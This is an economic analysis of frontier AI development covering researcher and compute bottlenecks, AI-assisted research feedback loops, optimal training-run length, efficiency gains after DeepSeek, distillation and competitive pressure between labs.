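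One H100 works about as well as another, and a lab with enough money can order tens of thousands. People who have trained a frontier model are scarcer because few companies have ever trained one, so a lab can't hire thousands of them. The labs compete for many of the same people, so part of any increase in the salary budget goes to higher pay for researchers already in the industry.

New researchers also need time to learn how the lab's code and training runs work, and the people best able to teach them are usually the busiest. Coordination gets harder too. Doubling a group from 100 researchers to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but in a large group two teams can easily spend a month on the same idea without knowing it.

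If a lab doubles its staff but keeps the same cluster, each researcher gets half as much compute, and waiting times can rise much faster than the number of jobs. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a job on a machine that is busy 80 per cent of the time waits, on average, four times as long as it takes to run. If the number of jobs rises by one eighth, the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait is nine times the running time. Real clusters run many jobs at once and give some of them priority, so the numbers will differ, but a lab that hires without buying chips will still have more people waiting for results.

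### AI agents as researchers

AI agents avoid some of these limits. A lab can start thousands of copies of a model without recruiting or training anyone. The copies still need chips for their experiments, and they may tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, which would lower λ.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, was an early example of AI improving AI. Whitfill and Wu note that its discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. Agents now do a much wider range of work. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reports that agents at Google DeepMind control part of the computing power and use it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model.

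The productivity figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary widely. In a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of roughly fourfold, also self-reported by staff. Another report found that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. None of these figures measures how much faster the models improved. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and the amount of code merged can grow faster than the number of good ideas.

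Tests of research skill also give mixed results. AI models generally beat people who get between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they do poorly on complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little time or computing power, and these results fit that pattern. A lab can find out in minutes whether a piece of code runs faster, but testing a new model design may need a large training run.

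When AI helps with some parts of the work much more than others, the parts it helps least limit the total gain. Suppose a training run has two parts that each cost one unit, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that part became free, the gain would be only twofold. Some parts also have a limit of their own. If a program already uses half of a chip's peak speed, no agent can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

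*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research as a whole, modeling AI research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Making AI cheaper to run helps with the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number that only people can do. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it covers only one of the two main bottlenecks.

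### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. The company's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

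In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Yet only days earlier, Schock had reported him as saying that the company was still some way from recursive self-improvement.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what the term means. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which Google DeepMind's agents clearly do. Some people reserve it for AI that has taken over the whole process, and others for progress that keeps speeding up by itself. AI can meet the first definition and make a major contribution while people remain in charge and the pace of progress stays the same.

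A capability index can also rise steadily even if the productivity figures above are right. If programming takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster, because waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next take as long as before. Diminishing returns can offset some of that gain, since researchers may need the extra help just to keep up the old pace. An idea that an agent finds today also can't affect the index until a new model has been trained with it.

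A faster release schedule is weak evidence about whether progress has sped up, because a lab can release models more often with a smaller improvement each time. The October report is more informative because it covers the trend in capability, though outsiders can't check the index or see what the trend would have been without AI's help.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much help from AI it would take for progress to accelerate by itself, even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to better methods. To find the strength of this loop, they multiply three quantities:

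loop strength = r × p × s

Here p is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point of AI capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. The last term, s, is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. They estimate s at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

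If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. With r at 1, p must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent a point, to reach that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that p has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came out. That gives a product of about 0.59, too low for the loop to sustain itself, though they see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

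A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. In their model, a constant strength of 0.59 would eventually raise the growth rate of efficiency to about 2.4 times what it would be without AI's help (1 ÷ (1 − 0.59)). The labs would have to keep adding people and chips for that growth to continue.

The conclusion is very sensitive to r. If research input triples every year and nothing else changes, the threshold depends on the rate of efficiency gains like this:

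| Efficiency gain per year | r | Rise in productivity per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% |

At a sixfold gain per year, the estimated 9 per cent is almost at the threshold, and at tenfold it is above it. Acceleration may still not have begun, because the higher estimates of the yearly gain include improvements from data that labs paid for separately. The 9 per cent is also rough, because it relies on people's own accounts of how much AI helps them. Google DeepMind's steady trend is some evidence that the loop was still below 1 there in October, though a loop only slightly above 1 might not show up in the trend for a while.

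The calculation also assumes that p stays constant when AI labour becomes abundant. If labour and compute are complements, p will fall as agents produce more ideas than the lab can test. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, extra labour then can't keep progress accelerating on a fixed supply of compute unless φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider that fairly implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress can keep accelerating as long as r is above 1.

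Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about working around a shortage of compute. It points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for final models, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments of the same quality every year. This helps if researchers can keep learning from models of a given capability, but much less if they have to test each idea near the frontier. Better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, so a lab that always splits its compute in the same way can run no more frontier-sized tests than before.

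### Hiring agents means buying chips

Running agents also takes compute. In July 2026, OpenAI said in an announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That is slightly more than a doubling every month, in line with the growth in researchers' use of coding agents described in section two. The share can't keep growing that fast for long, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, but a lab that relies on agents must now divide its chips between running them, testing their ideas and training the next model.

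When labs hired only people, a shortage of chips was a reason to spend more on salaries. AI agents run on chips, so their labour draws on the same computing budget as experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, a lab that adds agents also needs more chips to test what they propose. If they are substitutes, the lab can run fewer experiments, but it needs chips for the agents that replace them. More efficient agents would reduce the computing power needed for a given amount of research, though a lab in a hurry may prefer to run more agents.

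## What a lab loses by waiting for better methods

Training methods improve every year, so a lab ready to start a large run could always get a better model for the same money by starting later. If efficiency improves threefold a year, one of the lower estimates in section four, waiting six months multiplies effective compute by the square root of 3, or about 1.7. If it improves tenfold a year, the factor is about 3.2.

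The argument for waiting for better methods will still apply in six months, and a lab that always accepts it will never train anything. To decide when to start, the lab has to compare what it gains by waiting with what it loses.

### The cost of six months

Waiting saves less money than a frontier lab can expect to earn from a better model. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If efficiency improves threefold a year, a lab that waited six months could train an equally good model for about $290 million. That saves $210 million, or $35 million per month of delay. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the saving is $57 million per month.

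If the new model would add more than $35 million to monthly profit, the lab should train it now. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averages about $5.7 billion a month, so $35 million is about 0.6 per cent of it. Revenue isn't profit, and some labs sell far less, but a large lab would need little extra business to make training now more profitable than waiting.

Waiting is even worse if the lab already has the chips. At the rental prices in section two, leaving GPT-4.5's estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s idle for six months would cost between $260 million and $1.3 billion. The training run took an estimated 90 to 165 days. If the lab started at once and trained until the date the delayed run would have finished, it would get two to three times the computation, which is more than a 1.7-fold gain from better methods.

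Idle chips also lose value. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If the price of older chips falls to match, a chip loses about 18 per cent of its value in six months. A real lab would use its chips for experiments or customers while it waited, so waiting would cost less.

While a lab waits, the rest of the field keeps improving. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, or 7 points every six months, since the first reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much efficiency raises scores on this index, given in the previous section, implies that six months of better methods would add only about 3.6 points if efficiency triples each year. Much of the rest of the progress comes from larger computing budgets, which a lab doesn't get just by waiting.

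GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.1 on the index in December 2025. By June 2026, four newer models had broken the record in turn, and Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 162.5, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.2 Pro by six months to use better methods, the model would have gained 3.6 points and scored about 158.7, roughly level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already three months old by then. If methods improved tenfold a year, the delayed model would have matched the new record, but OpenAI would still have gone six months without a model at GPT-5.2 Pro's level to sell.

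A new ability is easy to charge for while it is scarce, but that period is short. Epoch AI expects open models that run on a personal computer to make most of what the best models can do widely available in less than a year. A company that delays a model by six months could lose half of that period or more.

### What a lab learns by going ahead

A lab also learns from its users. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 but didn't launch it until March 2023. In between, it released ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had paid about 200 people to test ChatGPT and saw little sign that it would succeed. When the public started using it, every system broke, including the login page. Engineers rushed more efficient inference code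 from research into the product.

OpenAI had wanted to test its infrastructure before GPT-4 came out, and it got a much harder test than it expected. If it had waited for GPT-4, it would have discovered the infrastructure problems more than three months later. A lab can also find a model's failures in users' conversations and turn them into tests and training tasks. This data is probably valuable, but outsiders can't tell how much a month of it improves the next model.

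Other problems appear only in large training runs. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook for Meta's OPT model, which was trained on 128 nodes, or servers, with about a thousand chips in total. Hardware failures interrupted the training at least every day or two. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster a hundred times larger would have one every 15 to 30 minutes, a rate that engineers can't fully prepare for on a small cluster.

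OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs. It was OpenAI's first run of that size, and Brockman called it a real engineering challenge. He agreed with his interviewer that Nvidia's newer hardware had been hard to get working at first, which may have delayed very large models. A lab that puts off its first big run on new hardware will have the same problems later, unless other companies solve them first and share the solutions.

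### The best length for a training run

The methods used in a long training run become outdated during the run. Suppose a lab has a fixed set of chips and a fixed date by which the model must be ready. It uses the best method available on the day it starts and can't change it midway. The lab has to decide how early to start.

The amount of computation is proportional to the length of the run, L, in years. But if the lab starts L years before the deadline, it gives up L years of improvement in methods. With efficiency growing at a continuous rate g, this reduces effective compute by a factor of e^(−gL):

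effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this curve is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when gL = 1. The best length is therefore:

L = 1/g

With threefold growth a year, g is ln(3), or 1.10, and the best run lasts 0.91 years, or about 11 months. With tenfold growth a year, g is 2.30 and the best run lasts about 5 months.

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. Extending a six-month run by starting a month earlier adds a sixth to the computation, while the older method is about 9 per cent less efficient, so the longer run is better. For a 12-month run, the extra month adds only about 8 per cent to the computation, which doesn't quite make up for the older method.

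The table shows how much effective compute a lab gets from runs of different lengths, as a share of the most it could get by the deadline:

| Length of run | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 88% |
| 6 months | 86% | 99% |
| 9 months | 98% | 83% |
| 12 months | 99.5% | 63% |
| 18 months | 86% | 30% |

Labs don't know the true rate of growth, but a six-month run does fairly well whether it is threefold or tenfold. An 18-month run could waste most of its potential. GPT-4.5's run lasted 90 to 165 days, which was somewhat short for threefold growth and about right for tenfold.

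### Adding better chips and bigger budgets

Methods aren't the only thing that improves while a lab waits. Sevilla and colleagues, who first worked out this rule, also considered cheaper computing and rising budgets. The growth rates simply add up, so each new source of improvement makes the best run shorter. Their yearly rates were 0.28 for hardware, 0.54 for methods and 1.03 for budgets:

| What improves while the lab waits | Best length of run |
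|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

In the last case, the lab can start now and add chips as it buys them, so it doesn't have to wait for next year's money. But the chips added later still have to use the method chosen at the start, so an outdated method wastes more and more computing power as the cluster grows. The best run in this case is therefore still shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and methods alone.

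The rate of 0.54 for methods came from image recognition and equals an improvement of only about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI has since redone the calculation, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, and found that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It left out rising budgets because labs can now add chips during a run. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49-fold a year, the best length falls to 8 months, or to between 4 and 5 months if methods improve tenfold a year.

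In Epoch AI's sample of 38 large language models, training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, labs will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

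The rule assumes a fixed deadline, but many labs have none and could let a promising run continue. Sevilla and colleagues reply that labs start at many different times, so in any quarter the model with the most compute will tend to come from a lab whose run was close to the best length. This reply works if compute decides which model is best, which may not always be true, for the reasons given in section four.

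Labs can also change some methods during a training run. They save copies of the model as it trains, so they can resume from one with different data or a better optimizer. They can also apply the latest post-training to a model they pre-trained months ago. If methods improve threefold a year and a lab could adopt half of that improvement (measured in doublings) during a run, the best run length would double to about 22 months.

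Other considerations favour shorter runs. The rule doesn't account for what else the chips could be used for, such as experiments or serving customers. Progress is also uncertain, and a company that expects surprises shouldn't tie up its computing in one long project. A lab that rents its chips has even less reason to start early, since it can wait until shortly before the deadline and rent many more for a short time. That isn't possible for the very largest runs because nobody has enough spare chips to rent out.

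### Why GPT-5 was the smaller run

OpenAI faced a version of this choice in 2025. GPT-4.5 came out in February after a very large pre-training run, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed in August. It used less training compute and did better on many useful tasks.

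According to Epoch AI, OpenAI found a much cheaper way to improve its models. Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, the first reasoning models showed that tripling post-training compute could help at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pre-training costs an extra $400 million.

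Epoch AI estimates that newer post-training methods let a lab cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training gave the same result as $200 million of pre-training with older post-training methods. The figures are illustrative and based on limited data, and the saving varies by test.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the compute to apply the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. In post-training, a model has to attempt a great many tasks, and each attempt takes more time and compute when the model is bigger. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments to make the methods work at that size, and more high-quality training tasks, which take time to design and collect.

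Rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI, and Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt to build GPT-5. So OpenAI seems to have done as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

A much larger run would also have taken chips away from other work. If GPT-5's training compute had grown as much as that of earlier versions, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and such a run would have tied up about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", since the company needed those chips for customers and experiments.

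Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have waited another year and released a significantly better, scaled-up GPT-5. Astra, its next much larger model, came out 13 months after GPT-5. In the first nine of those months, other OpenAI models set a new record on Epoch AI's index five times, raising OpenAI's best score from 150 to about 162. If OpenAI had held everything back for one big release, it would have had little to offer in that time.

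This account comes from outsiders, and cheaper inference may also have contributed. OpenAI spent far more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, so it was not cutting back on research. But it had less time and spare compute than it wanted, and the new method gave better returns than a bigger training run.

### The return of the large run

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had been cheap to scale because it started so small, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if post-training starts at a hundredth of the cost of pre-training, it catches up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training costs as much as tripling pre-training.

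The prediction seems to have been right. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, described Astra as the company's largest-scale training run. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's training compute or design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them would provide at least 2.5 times the computing power of GPT-4.5's cluster. If Astra was trained on that many Blackwell chips, it would have used more training compute than GPT-4.5 unless its run was much shorter or less efficient.

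Clark said that the tests OpenAI runs during pre-training showed a bigger jump from its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. The improvement looks smaller on Epoch AI's index, where Astra scores 166 and Sol 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, four points is about three and a half months of progress for the field. Astra, which came from a larger training run, set a record in mathematics but was still behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

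### Waiting is different from research

The 1.7-fold gain from waiting depends on somebody continuing to find better methods. If every lab stopped work for six months, they would all resume with the methods they had before. A lab that stops alone can use whatever the others publish, but it can't count on getting the methods they keep secret.

Suppose a lab has one year and a fixed cluster, and nobody else is doing research. If it leaves the chips idle for six months and then trains for six, it gets half the effective compute of a full-year run. If it spends the first six months on experiments and keeps improving its methods' efficiency threefold a year, it gets 0.5 × 1.73, or about 87 per cent. It also has a better method for the next model, which might well be worth the 13 per cent it gives up.

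Labs usually don't have to choose between training a model now and looking for better methods, because they can train one model while they look for methods for the next. Postponing a final training run may also free up little compute for research. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so cancelling all of them would have increased the compute for its other research by only about 11 per cent.

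The trade-off between training a large model and running experiments is harsher when one training run would take half the company's chips, but bigger data centres ease it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest site to be able to do more than twice that many runs a month by the end of 2026. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A lab with that much capacity can train a large model and run many sizeable experiments at once.

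Training a model now can also help the lab find better methods later. According to Clark, earlier models played a major role in supervising Astra's training, which was a first for OpenAI. OpenAI could not have had that help if it had waited for better methods before training those earlier models.

Labs are still tempted to leave hard work for future AI. Brockman gave the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Preparing them for new hardware can take many months, and OpenAI has had to decide whether to do it or wait until AI can. In his experience, AI always takes a little longer than expected to become able to do such work. But some of the work people do instead of waiting is wasted. OpenAI's staff spent much of 2026 painstakingly writing instructions to show its models how to do things at the company, and a number of those instructions now make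 Astra perform worse.

It can make sense to delay a training run for a particular method that is nearly ready. A lab that waits two of the six months before its deadline loses a third of its computation, so the method has to bring at least a 1.5-fold gain. General progress in methods, at threefold a year, would bring only a 1.2-fold gain in two months. A tenfold gain like the one from reasoning methods would easily be worth the wait if the lab could be confident of making the method work at full scale in time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could not be confident of that in 2025.

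## Why competition turns savings into larger training runs

A lab that learns to train the same model with a third of the compute can save the money or spend its original budget on a better model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests and had apparently cost very little to train. Labs went on to buy many more chips. Many investors had expected them to buy fewer, because a good model seemed to need so few, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by 17 per cent in a day.

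### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Soon after R1 came out, Matthew Barnett estimated in an essay for Epoch AI that V3 had used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models, although it performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Most of that saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so by the standard formula Llama used about 11 times as much compute.

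Such a model is hard to train well, and DeepSeek used several methods to do it. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that run the other experts sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use, but the penalty also interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead steered tokens directly towards underused experts. It also had some experts process every token, so that the others didn't all have to learn the same common knowledge. Another method, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory at inference.

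Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that o1 took perhaps ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess based on the assumptions that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training.

The $5.6 million cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 alarmed investors, but it covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. If the final run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the computing needed to develop V3 cost about $56 million. The comparison with Llama also makes DeepSeek look better because Meta had deliberately chosen a conventional design instead of a mixture-of-experts model.

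Barnett saw nothing very unusual in V3, since the compute needed for a given level of performance was already falling about threefold a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar point in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that a more intelligent model is worth so much that companies spend everything they save through better methods on training smarter models, limited only by their finances. He had an interest in saying so, because Anthropic depended on investors who would pay for ever more chips.

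The labs' later actions support his view. OpenAI's computing budget more than doubled in 2025, and Anthropic's nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. DeepSeek used about three times as much training compute for V4 as for V3. DeepSeek's methods may have had little to do with the American companies' increase, since much of it paid for serving customers and they had planned some of it before R1. But spending did not fall as investors had feared.

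### When a cheaper method calls for a bigger run

Barnett gives two reasons why spending might rise as training gets cheaper. The first, which he calls the performance effect, is that a better method gets a more capable model out of a run of any given size, so a larger run can become worth paying for.

Suppose a lab has decided on a $500 million training run, because doubling it would cost another $500 million and earn less than that. Then someone finds a method that doubles efficiency. The lab can now train its original model for $250 million, or get the result of the doubled run for $500 million. What it should do depends on how much more it would earn from each further doubling of effective compute:

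| Market for better models | Value of first doubling | Value of second doubling | Best run with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly saturated | $200 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| Steady | $400 million | $400 million | $500 million |
| Growing | $400 million | $600 million | $1 billion |

In the saturated market, the lab would have to pay $250 million for an improvement worth $200 million, so it keeps the savings. In the growing market, the new method gives the lab the first improvement for free, and the lab then pays $500 million for a second one worth $600 million. In the steady market, the lab gets a better model but has no reason to change its budget. The performance effect therefore raises spending only if each improvement is worth more than the last, or if the method works better in larger runs, like those in section four.

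Barnett expects V3's methods to keep improving performance even in the largest runs. But distillation mostly has an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of capability without improving the best model.

Barnett's second reason is the substitution effect. When AI services get cheaper, customers can afford more and better ones. If AI can replace other things they pay for, above all human labour, they may end up spending more on AI in total. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which section five applied to researchers and compute. Here it applies to AI and everything else that people buy. When the price of AI changes, spending on AI relative to other spending changes by this factor:

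(new price ÷ old price)^(1 − σ)

| σ | Price of AI halves | Price of AI falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71× | 0.32× |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| 2 | 2× | 10× |

As AI gets cheaper, people use more of it. If σ is below 1, the extra use is too small to offset the lower price. If σ is above 1, total spending on AI rises faster than spending on other things.

After R1, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox to predict a rise. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Barnett also expects spending on AI to rise, but he doesn't trust the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, because people increase their consumption by less than they save. More efficient water use has often led people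 to use more water, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs, and no economic law determines which pattern AI will follow.

As computing got cheaper, spending on computers first rose and then fell as a share of the US economy. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion after inflation. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of the economy in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, even though chips kept getting cheaper, and was about 0.6 per cent by early 2025. Barnett suggests that consumer markets had become saturated. Someone who owns a smartphone gets little from a second one, because a person can only use one at a time.

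Spending on AI computing, by contrast, has risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved, so better methods don't always reduce spending. The rise may also have had other causes, such as investors' hopes. The boom is large even by the standards of 2000. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5 per cent of US economic output in 2027, although that probably includes buildings and power equipment as well as computers.

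Barnett thinks the AI market could avoid saturating as the smartphone market did, because AI might do people's jobs. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US economic output, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware in early 2025. If AI never gets much beyond chatbots, though, he expects the market to saturate and better methods to reduce spending.

### Why compute protects a lead better than ideas

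In the saturated market above, the lab halved its training run and saved $250 million. That works only if its rivals do the same. A rival that uses the new method with its full budget will have the better model, and customers can switch. A lab may therefore lose a lot by not improving its model, even if a better one would gain it little, especially if new methods reach its rivals quickly.

Advances usually spread between labs through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Open models are easy to study, and even a closed model shows that something is possible. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. A commentary in Fortune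 (2025), published in the week of the DeepSeek panic, described the advantage of reaching a GPT-4-level model first as "fleeting".

Labs can copy each other's training methods but not each other's chips, so a method they share preserves the larger lab's lead. If one lab trains with 10^26 FLOP and another with 10^25, and both adopt a method that is three times as efficient, their effective compute rises to 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^25, and the gap is still tenfold. If only the smaller lab had the method, the gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold until the larger lab copied it. To close the whole gap, the smaller lab would need a tenfold gain from methods that its rival lacks. When efficiency improves threefold a year, that is about two years of progress for the whole field.

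In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and many developers face a gap of this size. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether such companies could close the gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller companies more than the larger ones.

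Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies can consistently out-invent larger ones. A shortage of chips does push smaller companies to take risks on methods that might save a lot of compute, while a frontier lab has much more to lose if a gamble fails. DeepSeek developed its attention method and GRPO in this position. But larger labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

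Copying methods doesn't favour smaller labs much either, because larger labs can copy their methods too. DeepSeek published its methods, so OpenAI and Google could use them on far more chips. Training a copy also takes time. Even if a lab understood a rival's method on the day the model came out and immediately started a three-month training run, the rival would have those three months to move ahead.

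Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. That claim supports its lobbying for continued US restrictions on chip exports to China, but Epoch AI comes to much the same conclusion. Compute only partly protects the American lead, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

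### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation is the smaller companies' best chance of catching up because it does little for the leaders (see section four). About 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's R1, a tiny fraction of a normal pre-training set, can be enough for useful distillation. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The results of distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family show how much ability a model can pick up this way. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains difficult science questions:

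| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. Epoch AI likewise found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Savings on one test may therefore be a poor guide to a model's general ability. Across a broad range of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Smaller companies also need their own reinforcement learning to match the leaders'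 reasoning skills, and a leading lab can keep its best model private.

By December 2026, open models had come quite close to closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

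A tenfold compute gap should put a lab more than three months behind the leaders. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 13-fold a year. A lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about 11 months behind. A three-month lag would correspond to only a 1.9-fold gap in effective compute. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, the lab would be about 7 months behind, and a three-month lag would correspond to a 2.6-fold gap.

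So if Moonshot had a tenth of its rivals' training compute, it must have made up a factor of about four or five in some other way. Epoch AI thought distillation might provide about that much. But Moonshot's compute gap may be less than tenfold, and the true lag is longer because the leading labs have models that the public can't use. Open models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

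Compute therefore protects a lab's lead, but not for long if the lab stops scaling up. Open models are three to six months behind, so a frontier lab that skipped a generation to save money could soon be selling a model no better than one customers can download for free.

### The fear of slowing down alone

The people who run frontier labs increasingly say that they would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a famous problem from game theory to explain why they keep racing anyway. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Here are some made-up payoffs for one lab, where a higher number is better. The assurance game is a related problem in which the lab has less to gain from cheating:

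| One lab's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

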